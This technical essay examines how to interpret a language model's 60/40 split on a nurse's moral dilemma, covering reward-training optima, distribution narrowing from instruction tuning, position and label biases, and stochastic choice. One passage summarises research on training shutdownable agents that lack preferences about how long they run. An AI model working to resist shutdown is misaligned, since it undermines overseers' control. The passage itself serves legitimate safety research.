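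The derivation also assumes that the reward depends only on the answer. Real reward models score the whole response, including its tone and the quality of its explanation. Suppose the reference model is evenly split and every "keep" response scores 0.5. Half of the "report" responses are well written and score 0.6, while the clumsy other half score 0.4. The average reward is the same for both answers, yet at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum is about 61/39 in favour of reporting. The well-written "report" responses gain more probability than the clumsy ones lose, because the effect of reward on probability is exponential. So differences in writing quality can produce a split very close to the one in the nurse example, with no preference for either value.

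Some training methods have a different optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some recent methods measure the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one. With an even reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.04 still gives 60/40, but a gap of 0.5 gives about 91/9 instead of more than 99/1. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, uses no reward, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that it optimises a fundamentally different objective. If 60% of the examples for dilemmas like the nurse's recommended reporting, a perfect imitator would recommend it 60% of the time.

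Developers usually combine these methods in several stages, so the reference model for reward training has often already had supervised fine-tuning. A model also uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on quite different requests can change its answer to the nurse. The formula is therefore better for showing what could produce a 60/40 split than for inferring the reward from the split. A researcher with access to both versions can still report the change in log-odds between them if the prompts are comparable.

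### How instruction tuning narrows the distribution

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide the most detailed comparison so far in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to produce answers in stated proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and made 200 separate calls for each target at a temperature of 1. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and requested shares. With two options, this equals the absolute difference in either option's share, so a model that always answers "report" when asked to do so 60% of the time has an error of 0.40.

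Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. The five targets were a fair coin, a 70/30 split and three distributions over the numbers 1 to 5. They counted an error above 0.20 as a failure.

| Model | Base: average error | Base: failures | Instruction-tuned: average error | Instruction-tuned: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 2 of 5 | 0.34 | 4 of 5 |
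| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 2 of 5 | 0.45 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 2 of 5 | 0.54 | 5 of 5 |

The base models were not reliable samplers either. All three failed on the same two targets, which were uneven distributions over five numbers. On the 70/30 target, the closest one to the nurse's split, the instruction-tuned Llama did better than its base model, with an error of 0.02 compared with 0.15. The "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for that case. The instruction-tuned Mistral and Qwen models both had an error of 0.30 on this target, the same as a model that always gives the majority answer.

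To see when the error appears, Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The average error was 0.236 for the base model and 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning. It rose to 0.411 after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Each stage builds on the one before, so these increases don't measure how much each method would add on its own. Reward training can't be the whole explanation, because the error already rises at the supervised stage, and Mistral's developers describe their model as fine-tuned without human-feedback reinforcement learning.

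Additional training doesn't seem to increase the error by itself. Qwen2.5-Coder is a useful control because its developers continued training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and code instead of instructions. Its average error was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version's was 0.540.

The prompts are another possible explanation for the gap. Jang and colleagues gave the base models three worked examples before each question, because base models often don't follow bare instructions, and gave the instruction-tuned models only the question, in their chat format. In a further test, they used the worked examples throughout and changed only the weights, adding to the base model a growing fraction of the difference between its weights and the tuned model's. For Qwen2.5, the error rose from 0.198 with none of the difference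 added to 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The weights therefore account for most of the gap, though the comparison in the table, where Qwen reached 0.540, seems to exaggerate their effect somewhat.

The same models could usually describe the distributions that they failed to produce. When asked to choose A 70% of the time, GPT-4o answered A in all 200 calls. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200, so the instruction did affect its answers. Across seven changes to the prompt, including step-by-step reasoning, the average error over the five targets stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. When they asked for the whole distribution in one response, as a list of example draws or a set of probabilities, the error was 0.03. The base Llama model could also describe distributions, with an error below 0.20 on every target, so this ability was present before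 instruction tuning.

Raising the temperature doesn't fix this. In the 70/30 task, the log-odds between GPT-4o's two leading answers were 14.75, while a 70/30 split requires 0.847. The temperature would need to be about 17 by the one-token formula, but the service allows at most 2.

The nurse's prompt doesn't ask for any particular proportion, so a model that answers "report" 100 times out of 100 isn't failing at a task. But post-training can concentrate a model's output even when the prompt explicitly asks for variety, which is a reason to distrust near-unanimous answers. A result of 98% "report" may come as much from this narrowing as from a large gap in value. A 60/40 split that remains after post-training is more surprising, and a researcher should look for a specific cause, such as a position effect.

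A similar narrowing appears when models are asked for random numbers. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the Llama-3.1 base model and four post-trained versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The post-trained versions' answers were at least roughly ten times further from an even distribution than the base model's, and the version from Llama's developer answered 7 most of the time. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing bias. Of the four post-trained versions, the one with only supervised fine-tuning was closest to even, which fits the order of the OLMo-2 stages.

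### Evidence from opinions and moral questions

Opinion surveys are a more relevant test than a preference for the number 7, which has little to do with values. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built OpinionQA from surveys of the American public and compared the respondents' answers with those of nine models, some base and some tuned with human feedback. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, summarise this and later work as finding that models' answers are less diverse than people's, especially in instruction-tuned models. The answers of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were also closer to those of the demographic groups that the company's annotators came from.

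Jang and colleagues found the same narrowness on 100 OpinionQA questions. They had GPT-4o answer as people with specified demographic traits, and ran each of 100 person-question combinations 50 times. In 57 of them, the answer never changed. Pooling one answer from each of 100 simulated people gave an average error of 0.46 against the real survey results, while asking once for the distribution of public opinion gave an error of 0.22.

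In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 144 scenarios from 727 Americans, on a scale from extremely immoral to extremely moral. They then asked four post-trained models to rate each scenario 500 times. The spread of the models' ratings poorly matched the spread among people, and asking the models to estimate the human distribution generally worked better. But in the repeated condition, the researchers asked the models only for a moral rating, not to imitate anyone, so a narrow spread was a legitimate response. The result is good evidence that repeated samples don't estimate human disagreement, but it doesn't establish much about whether the models' own ratings were too uniform.

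The estimates weren't always good, either. Qwen-3-32B gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and GPT-3.5 did better when it estimated the mean and standard deviation than when it gave proportions directly. Even a perfect estimate would only describe what people would do, which isn't what the nurse asked. An assistant that states that 60% of people would report the colleague may still recommend reporting every time.

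Direct comparisons of base and post-trained models on moral dilemmas are rarer. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much more probability a model gives to an option that violates a moral norm when it must act than when it must only judge. For the OLMo-3 base model, the difference was 0.041 over 359 scenarios, and 0.024 when the researchers removed the pressure to misbehave. Since this gap exists before post-training, some of the assistant's behaviour may come from pretraining. Preference optimisation then shifted the model towards the advantageous option by about 0.011, or about one percentage point, even with nothing at stake. The researchers don't regard the base model's figure as a validated comparison with the post-trained model, partly because the two need different prompt formats.

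*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares matched base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It finds that the base models already distinguish internally between kinds of moral language, and that post-training alters these distinctions selectively, in ways that differ between families. This is compatible with a 60/40 split being inherited from the base model, but a model can represent a moral distinction without using it to decide.

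Post-training can also remove the split by changing the kind of answer the model gives. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) put contested yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 models. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the post-trained versions much more often presented both sides. A post-trained model might respond to the nurse by explaining the case for both reporting and confidentiality. If the researcher forces the model to pick one, the 60/40 split describes a choice it would rarely make in normal use.

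### Should a model reproduce human disagreement?

Whether a narrow distribution is a defect depends on what the model is for. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish several ways in which a model can accommodate disagreement. Under distributional pluralism, its answers occur in the same proportions as in a chosen population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the condition as

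$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $P_M$ is the model's probability of answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_H$ is the share of people in group $g$ who give that answer. Under Overton pluralism, a single response covers the range of reasonable views, as Llama 2's two-sided answers did.

The case for matching proportions is strongest when the model stands in for a population, for instance to pilot a survey, because a model that always gives the majority answer leaves out minority views. Korbak and colleagues argue more generally that a model shouldn't produce only the top-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. One reason they give is that a full distribution makes it possible to measure the model's uncertainty.

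However, matching the proportions is not enough to represent a population. Williams and colleagues simulated answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey for ten demographic groups. A model fine-tuned on text from each group came closer to the real proportions than a model only told which group to imitate. The fine-tuned model was slightly worse at reproducing which opinions go together, and neither method matched the human pattern. A model could reproduce the 60/40 split on reporting and still combine those answers with others in ways that real people rarely do.

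Someone also has to choose the population. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) lists all users worldwide, a local community, experts and marginalised groups as options. In the nurse's case, hospital patients might favour reporting more than nurses do, so the target would depend on which group was chosen.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that each user gets one response, not a distribution, and that the response depends on what the user has said. This is the strongest objection to making an assistant match a population's distribution of answers. If an assistant matched a population split 60/40, two nurses who sent identical messages could get opposite advice, and whether a dangerous colleague kept working would depend on a random draw. Sorensen and colleagues themselves accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.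 One considered answer that acknowledges the disagreement seems clearly better for advice with stakes like these, though giving the same answer every time would be useless for simulating a survey.

The developer's choice between these goals also affects what a measured frequency can reveal. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a method that aligns a model's answers with measured distributions of human values, and contrasts it with an earlier method by Feng and colleagues, which combines the outputs of models for different communities, weighted by each community's share of the population. Suppose 60% of the people surveyed would always report and 40% never would. A model that reproduced them faithfully would answer "report" 60% of the time. That frequency would only reflect the share of people who would report, so we couldn't use it to infer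 how many endangered patients it takes to offset one broken confidence, either for the model or for anyone in the survey.

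## Separating the choice from option order, labels and wording

After choosing a post-trained model and fixing its decoding settings, a researcher still has to decide which option comes first, how to label the options, and how to word the nurse's message. These choices don't change how many patients are at risk, but any of them can change the model's answer. The researcher therefore varies them and checks whether the 60/40 split changes.

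### The counterbalanced design

In a counterbalanced design, every version of one feature appears equally often with every version of the others. In the nurse's dilemma, "report" comes first in half of the prompts. Labels need counterbalancing too, because if the first option is always A, moving "report" to second place also changes its label to B, and the researcher can't tell which change mattered. Adding prompts that list B first solves this and gives four layouts. A list that starts with B looks odd, which might itself affect the answer, so it helps to include labels with no obvious order, such as M and T.

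Four layouts, three pairs of labels and five paraphrases of the message make 60 combinations. Sampling each one 20 times takes 1,200 calls. If the model answers with a single label and the service returns token probabilities, 60 calls are enough.

The paraphrases have to keep the facts the same. Replacing "impaired" with "drunk" makes the danger more specific and perhaps more serious, and we would want a model to respond to that. Someone who hasn't seen the results should check that the versions describe the same case.

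The balance matters because an uneven mix of layouts changes the pooled frequency. The earlier model answers "report" 100% of the time when that option comes first and 20% when it comes second. If "report" comes first in three quarters of the prompts, the pooled frequency is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ instead of 0.6. Even the balanced figure doesn't reveal the order effect, because a model unaffected by order could also answer "report" 60% of the time. The researcher should therefore publish the result for every cell before pooling them.

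### How much of the variation lies between prompts

Let $p_v$ be the choice probability of "report" for prompt version $v$, let $V$ be the number of versions, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_v$ over all of them. If we code "report" as 1 and "keep the confidence" as 0, the variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen version is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. It splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{V}\sum_v p_v(1-p_v) + \frac{1}{V}\sum_v (p_v-\bar p)^2 .$$

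The total variance in choices is the variance within prompts plus the variance between prompts. The first comes from repeated samples of the same text giving different answers, and the second comes from different texts having different choice probabilities. If one option is chosen in 60% of the pooled samples, the total is always $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, but the split between the two parts can vary widely.

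| What produces the pooled 60% | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every version gives 60/40 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Six of ten wordings always give "report" and four never do | 0 | 0.24 |
| "Report" wins 100% when listed first and 20% when listed second | 0.08 | 0.16 |

If every version gives a 60/40 split, the layouts and wordings tested don't explain it. The researcher can then report 60% as the choice probability for the dilemma, not just for one prompt. The split could still come from a small graded gap, coin flips or alternating rankings.

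If the wording decides everything, the model gives a fixed answer to each message, and the 60% is only the share of the researcher's ten wordings that lead to "report". Dropping three of those six wordings would lower it to three in seven, or 43%. The 60% is therefore not evidence of a slight preference for safety, and the researcher should look for what the six wordings have in common. Taking more samples per wording wouldn't improve the estimate of how the model responds to nurses in general, because ten wordings count as only about ten observations.

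In the last row, order accounts for two thirds of the variance, and the remaining third comes entirely from prompts in which "report" is second. The options' content has some influence, but the pooled 60% doesn't measure its strength.

Sampling noise makes the variance between prompts look larger than it is. With 20 samples per cell and a true 60/40 split everywhere, the observed frequencies would still have a variance of about $0.24/20 = 0.012$ between cells. The researcher has to subtract this sampling variance before concluding that wording matters. Temperature also affects the result, because at temperature zero nearly all the variance lies between prompts by construction.

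*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar check in its MoralChoice survey. The researchers presented 28 models with 687 scenarios that had a clearly preferable action and 680 that were ambiguous. Each scenario appeared in six forms, combining three question templates with both option orders, and the models answered at a temperature of 1. The action likelihood is a model's probability of choosing an action in one form, and the marginal action likelihood is the average over all six.

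Scherrer and colleagues measure uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. For two options, the entropy in bits is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain answer. They calculate the entropy of the marginal action likelihood and also the average entropy of the separate forms. The difference between the two is a measure of how much the forms disagree, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and their consistency score is one minus this divergence. In the example where order matters, the marginal entropy is 0.97 bits, the average entropy of the two orders is 0.36, and the other 0.61 comes from the disagreement between them. The conclusion is the same as with variance, since most of the apparent uncertainty comes from the layout.

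The 2023 models mostly chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were mostly uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some models were uncertain even in the clear scenarios. Some of these changed their answer with the form of the question, while others were uncertain in every form. A marginal action likelihood near 50% would not distinguish the two groups. Scherrer and colleagues also concede that models that answer each form confidently but differently are hard to interpret, which is the problem with the ten wordings above. The marginal likelihood also depends on how much weight each form gets. They weight all six equally but leave that choice to the analyst, because nobody knows how often real users would phrase a question in each way.

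### Why averaging the two orders misleads

A common remedy for position effects is to run both orders and average the frequencies. This removes the advantage of whichever option the researcher happened to list first, but it doesn't give the choice probability that the model would have without a position effect. To see why, let $g$ be the part of the log-odds that depends on the content of the options (in the graded-gap account, $\beta\Delta$), and let $b$ be the advantage of coming first. Then

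$$\ln\frac{P(\text{report})}{P(\text{keep})} = g \pm b ,$$

with a plus sign when "report" comes first and a minus sign when it comes second.

Suppose $g = 0.4$ and $b = 3$. The log-odds of choosing "report" are 3.4 when it comes first and −2.6 when it comes second, so the model chooses it 97% and 7% of the time. These frequencies average 52%, but without $b$ the log-odds would be 0.4 and the frequency would be 60%. The researcher can recover the 60% by converting each frequency to log-odds before averaging, because $(3.4 - 2.6)/2 = 0.4$. Half the difference between the two log-odds gives $b$.

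Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this model to correct language models that judge which of two responses is better. They prove that when there is a position effect, averaging the frequencies pulls a preference towards 50% but still favours the right option. For small gaps, their approximation implies that averaging shrinks the log-odds by about 6% when $b = 0.5$ and by about 82% when $b = 3$. Two models with the same $g$ could therefore have pooled frequencies of 60% and 52% just because one is more sensitive to order. A researcher who compared the pooled figures would wrongly conclude that the models weigh safety differently.

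Modelling position explicitly also protects against unbalanced data. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 models, with every pair of responses shown in both orders. For five order-sensitive models, they then kept all but 5% of the comparisons in a single order. A fit without a position term became much worse at predicting human preferences, while fits with one stayed stable. The judgments concerned response quality rather than moral dilemmas, but the statistical problem is the same.

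A strong position effect makes the log-odds estimate less precise, because answers that are almost always the same contain little information about the size of a gap. With 50 samples in each order, the standard error of the estimated $g$ in the example is about 0.49, which is larger than $g$ itself. Without a position effect, 100 samples would give a standard error of about 0.20. To reach that precision with the position effect, the researcher would need nearly six times as many samples.

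The method fails for the model with frequencies of 100% and 20%, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. If the 100% comes from 50 samples, the true probability could be as low as 93%. Combining 93% with the 20% from the other order gives an order-free probability of about 64%. If the true probability is instead 99.9%, the order-free probability is about 94%. The pooled 60% is therefore consistent with anything from a modest to a very strong preference for reporting. Token probabilities, if available, would narrow this range.

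A more basic problem is that the log-odds model has two parameters and the two orders give only two numbers, so it fits almost any result. Another explanation fits 97% and 7% equally well. Suppose the language model picks whichever option comes first in 90% of samples and ignores order in the other 10%, where it chooses "report" 68% of the time. The order-free probability is then 68%, not 60%. Changing the number of patients could distinguish these explanations. If position adds to the log-odds, a large enough danger should produce "report" nearly every time in either order. If the language model picks the first option in 90% of samples regardless of content, it can choose "report" at most 10% of the time when "report" is listed second.

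The same formula can separate the effect of position from the effect of the label when the design includes all four combinations of the two. Suppose that coming first adds 2 to an option's log-odds and coming second subtracts 2, while the label A adds 1 and B subtracts 1.

| Layout | Log-odds of "report" | Choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Report" first, labelled A | 0.4 + 2 + 1 = 3.4 | 97% |
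| "Report" first, labelled B | 0.4 + 2 − 1 = 1.4 | 80% |
| "Report" second, labelled A | 0.4 − 2 + 1 = −0.6 | 35% |
| "Report" second, labelled B | 0.4 − 2 − 1 = −2.6 | 7% |

A researcher who always lists A first sees only the top and bottom rows. Those rows are enough to recover the 0.4, but the position effect of 3 then combines the effect of an option's place with the effect of its label.

### Why position matters most in close choices

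Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, apply this correction to twelve models that choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio has an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. The model replies with A or B, and every pair also appears with the portfolios swapped. A always comes first, so their position term includes any effect of the label. They found no meaningful difference when they used random tokens as labels, which suggests that position matters more than the letter. However, they give no figures for this check.

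Some position effects are very large. When both options were the same portfolio, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 31B put nearly all their probability on one of the two labels. This is harmless in itself, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. Buchanan and Foster argue in their main text that models show the bias only when the options are identical, so it has no economic consequence.

Their appendix contradicts this. It reports how often seven open models chose the same position in both layouts, and so switched portfolios when the positions were swapped. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted preferences valued both portfolios equally. The nurse's dilemma is also a tradeoff, and a 60/40 split suggests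 a close one, so position is a plausible explanation for the split. Some researchers interpret position-driven choices as a sign of indifference, but that interpretation needs a separate test.

The position model explains most of this pattern without further assumptions. Position determines which answer is more likely whenever $b$ is larger than the gap in content, so the same $b$ that decides close choices has no visible effect on easy ones. A researcher therefore can't rule out a position effect in the nurse's dilemma by showing that order doesn't change the model's answer when a thousand patients are in danger.

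The effect of option order isn't constant either. For Qwen3-8B, the estimated advantage of the first option was about +0.3 on one set of portfolio pairs and averaged about −1.0 on randomly chosen sets, so a value of $b$ from one dilemma may be wrong for another. Comparing both orders of the same dilemma avoids this problem, because the correction only requires $b$ to be the same in those two prompts.

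Asking for reasoning before the answer didn't remove the effect of option order in the four models that Buchanan and Foster tested. The estimated advantage of the first option rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, and it also rose for Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-8B, it went from 0.30 to −1.14, so the effect became stronger and reversed to favour the second option. Reasoning also made all four models respond more strongly to expected return, but the effect of position grew faster in every case.

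### Repeatable answers that change with the wording

Wording can change the position effect, so the design crosses wording with position instead of testing them separately. Buchanan and Foster asked for the same portfolio choices in three formats. When the two portfolios were identical, Ministral 3 8B gave its favoured label an average of about 96% of the probability under the standard prompt, 64% under a compact version and 85% under a reworded one. All the models chose the clearly better portfolio in every format when there was one, so testing only easy cases would have missed this variation.

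A model that gives the same answer when a dilemma is repeated may still change its answer when the dilemma is varied. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) had eight models choose between pairs of values, such as security and self-direction, in seven professional fields, including healthcare and defence. Each combination of values, field, severity and time limit had five variants, for a total of 14,175 scenarios per model, all run at temperature zero. When Lee repeated some of the scenarios three to four weeks later, the models gave the same answer in 91.7% to 98.6% of cases. But all five variants led to the same choice in only 57.4% to 69.2% of combinations. Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from the variants rather than random noise.

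The two ranges are not directly comparable, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two, but the conclusion still holds after a rough correction. If answers varied no more across the variants than across the repeats, all five would agree in at least 80% of combinations for the least repeatable model and 97% for the most repeatable one. The observed figures are well below these.

It's less clear that wording is the cause. The prompt specified only the conditions and told the model to construct a concrete dilemma itself, so each variant had its own story. One story might put thousands of people at risk and another only a few, and a model with fixed value weights could reasonably choose differently. Lee balanced the order of the options over the whole benchmark, but this doesn't rule out position effects among the five variants of a combination. The study is good evidence that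 a model's consistent answers to one repeated prompt are a poor guide to its answers in similar cases. To measure the effect of wording alone, the researcher has to write the paraphrases and hold the facts fixed, as in the counterbalanced design.

### Perturbing the network instead of the prompt

*Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) uses a similar decomposition but varies the model instead of the prompt. It applies dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units, while open models answer variants of the trolley problem (whether to sacrifice some people to save others). Each random pattern of missing units gives its own choice probability. The total entropy splits into the average entropy within each pattern, called conditional entropy, and the disagreement between patterns, called mutual information. A 60/40 split on the nurse's prompt would be all conditional entropy if every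 pattern gave 60/40, and all mutual information if "report" were certain under six patterns in ten and impossible under the other four.

Dropout raised total entropy mainly by increasing mutual information, while conditional entropy changed little. So the models became less certain mostly because their answers changed depending on which units were dropped. Dropout measures how easily a disturbance inside the network changes the answer, which varying the prompt can't show directly. But the assistant that answers the nurse normally runs with all its units, and a choice that stays the same under dropout could still depend entirely on which option comes first.

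## Testing whether a near-even split is indifference

Suppose the model answers "report" about 60% of the time in every layout and wording of the counterbalanced design. Researchers still disagree about whether such a 60/40 split reflects a slight preference for reporting, no preference, or a deliberate decision to leave the matter to chance. These interpretations predict different behaviour when the model is allowed not to choose, or when one option becomes slightly better.

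### Three readings of 60/40

Random utility models read the split as a slight preference. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the value of an outcome $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y) .$$

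Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two values, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Since $\Phi(0.253) = 0.6$, the average value of reporting is higher by about a quarter of $s$. Only a split of exactly 50/50 counts as indifference. The formula turns every split into a gap between two numbers, so it can't represent a pair of options that the model is unable to rank. It also doesn't explain the randomness. Abels and colleagues say that the precision parameter in their choice rule doesn't distinguish between the possible reasons why choices depart from the fitted values.

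*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite convention. It defines an agent as preferring X to Y if and only if the agent would choose X deterministically, and as lacking a preference if and only if the agent would choose between them stochastically. The paper says we would be inclined to think that a person who chose X 60% of the time lacks a preference. The nurse's assistant would also lack a preference under this definition.

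They aim to train agents that don't resist being shut down. Such an agent should care how well it does its task in the time it has, but have no preference between running for a short time and running for a long time. They define preference by behaviour partly because behaviour matters for this purpose, so their disagreement with random utility models is partly over what "preference" means. The definition has odd results when applied literally to a language model. A model that answers "report" 99% of the time would lack a preference, and the nurse's assistant would acquire one if someone set the temperature to zero. Their experiments use a graded measure, the entropy of the choice, which is 0.97 bits for a 60/40 split and 0.08 for 99/1.

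The two readings also differ in substance. Thornley and colleagues expect that a capable agent with no preference between outcomes won't pay to change their odds. Their example is a customer who gets a free ice cream in a flavour decided by a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavours has no reason to bribe the staff to bias the wheel, but one with a slight preference might pay a little.

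Some economists allow for a third possibility, that people want to randomise. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) cites an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017) in which 29% of subjects paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries. Neither a slight preference nor indifference explains this, because subjects with a slight preference could have taken the better lottery for free, and indifferent subjects had no reason to pay. A single paid flip could be a mistake, but the result suggests that some people value the randomisation itself.

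### An indifferent model need not flip a coin

If a model is indifferent between two options, every way of choosing is equally good. It could pick at random with equal odds, always take the first option or always take the option with a particular letter. Nothing in ordinary training would favour equal odds. Under the penalised reward training described earlier, two equally rewarded answers keep the odds they had in the reference model, which could be 60/40 or 95/5.

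Foster's study includes a case in which a model has no reason to favour either option. The case uses a game from Goeree and Holt (2001) in which the Row player wants to match the Column player, and Column wants to avoid a match. Each cell lists Row's prize first and then Column's, where $u$ is a base prize and $k$ is a multiplier.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $ku,\ u$ | $u,\ 2u$ |
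| Row plays Bottom | $u,\ 2u$ | $2u,\ u$ |

A predictable player loses to an opponent who has noticed the pattern, so in equilibrium both players randomise. If Row plays Top with probability $p$, Column expects $(2-p)u$ from Left and $(1+p)u$ from Right. These are equal at $p = 1/2$, whatever $k$ is. If Column plays Left with probability $q$, Row's two actions are equally good at $q = 1/k$. At $k = 2$, swapping both players' actions leaves the game unchanged, so each player's two actions differ only in their letters and listing order.

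Foster tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models played both roles with $k$ at 2, 4 and 8 and base prizes of \$10, \$100 and \$1,000, though nobody paid out any money. Each prompt had twelve versions, which combined three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning them to the actions and both listing orders. Each decision had its own new conversation. For each role and value of $k$, Foster collected 1,440 replies from each open model and 360 from each commercial model. The open models ran at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, both with and without reasoning.

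At $k = 2$, with reasoning, Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action as Row in all 1,440 replies. Nemotron did so in 1,438, Qwen3.8 in 1,432, and the commercial models in 348 to 355 of their 360. Because Foster counterbalanced the order of the actions, the pooled share of Top was still close to 50% for every model, as the equilibrium requires. But a real opponent who saw one of these prompts could have predicted the answer almost every time.

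Checking only for order effects can miss a bias toward particular labels. When Nemotron answered without reasoning, it chose the first-listed action in 49.9% of game replies, so it appeared unbiased. But it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the label was Z than when it was W.

When Row's prize for matching on Top rose, listing order lost most of its influence on Row's choices. At $k = 8$, all six models chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies with reasoning, close to the 96% of human subjects in the original experiment. This is poor strategy, since the equilibrium share is still 50%, but it suggests that the models had picked the first action to break a tie, because a better prize overrode that tendency.

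An even share can also result from failing to account for a relevant difference. In the Column role, Nemotron chose Left in about 47% of replies at both $k = 4$ and $k = 8$, although the equilibrium shares are 25% and 12.5%. It chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its Column replies. Column's own prizes don't depend on $k$, so its two actions look equally good if the opponent's incentives are ignored. Nemotron may have treated the choice as a tie only because it didn't account for those incentives.

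The same problem affected research on training language models to choose stochastically. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the approach of Thornley and colleagues to language models. They revised the paper in October 2026 after finding that option order had partly driven some of their earlier results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, random option order and reasoning before the answer.

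In the new version, four models choose how long to run before shutdown and how good their work will be. The entropy of the choice between the shorter and longer run is calculated from eight answers per prompt, four in each of two option orders. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.23 before the special training and between 0.65 and 0.88 afterwards. An even randomiser would average about 0.90 with eight answers, so the best result is close to that of random choice. However, a model that always picked whichever of its two favoured options came first would also score 1 on any prompt where the two orders swapped them. High pooled entropy is therefore convincing only if the entropy within each order is also high.

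### When a model tries to flip a coin

The models in the game might have failed to randomise because they weren't told to. To test this, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models what probabilities to use, for example to choose J with probability 1/2 and F otherwise. Foster tested nine target probabilities, from 1% to 99%.

When answering immediately with a target of 50%, Qwen3.8 chose the letter named in the instruction 66.5% of the time, Gemma 4 75.2% and Nemotron 81.0%. An indifferent model that tried to settle the nurse's dilemma by choosing at random with equal odds could therefore easily produce a 60/40 split, or a more lopsided one. A researcher who took the 10-point departure from 50% as a slight preference for safety would be mistaking a bias in how the model randomizes for a preference.

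Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. When the target probabilities were unequal, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 each chose the letter with the higher probability in all 3,840 replies. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 46 times, compared with 1,450 times when it answered immediately. Qwen3.8's average error over the nine targets rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. At a target of 50%, Haiku chose the named letter 63% of the time and Luna chose it 84% of the time. Gemini chose it 35% of the time when it came first and 67% when it came second, for an average of 51%.

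The models' reasoning in the game shows a similar gap between working out a distribution and sampling from it. Foster read 68 randomly selected replies from the games with $k = 4$ and $k = 8$. In all of those from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, and Haiku as Column, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then chose Top because it had to pick one.

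Showing the models their previous choices moved the shares towards 50% but didn't make the choices random. In sequences of ten decisions with a target of 50%, five of the six models chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time, but they did so by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do that in about 12. This is a good reason to put each sample in a new conversation. If a researcher asked the nurse's question ten times in one chat, a model could alternate between the answers and look perfectly balanced.

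Access to an external random number largely fixed the problem. Foster gave the models a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, they used it in nearly every decision. The average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what exact randomisation would give with these sample sizes. The models had understood the instruction but could not follow it reliably without the tool.

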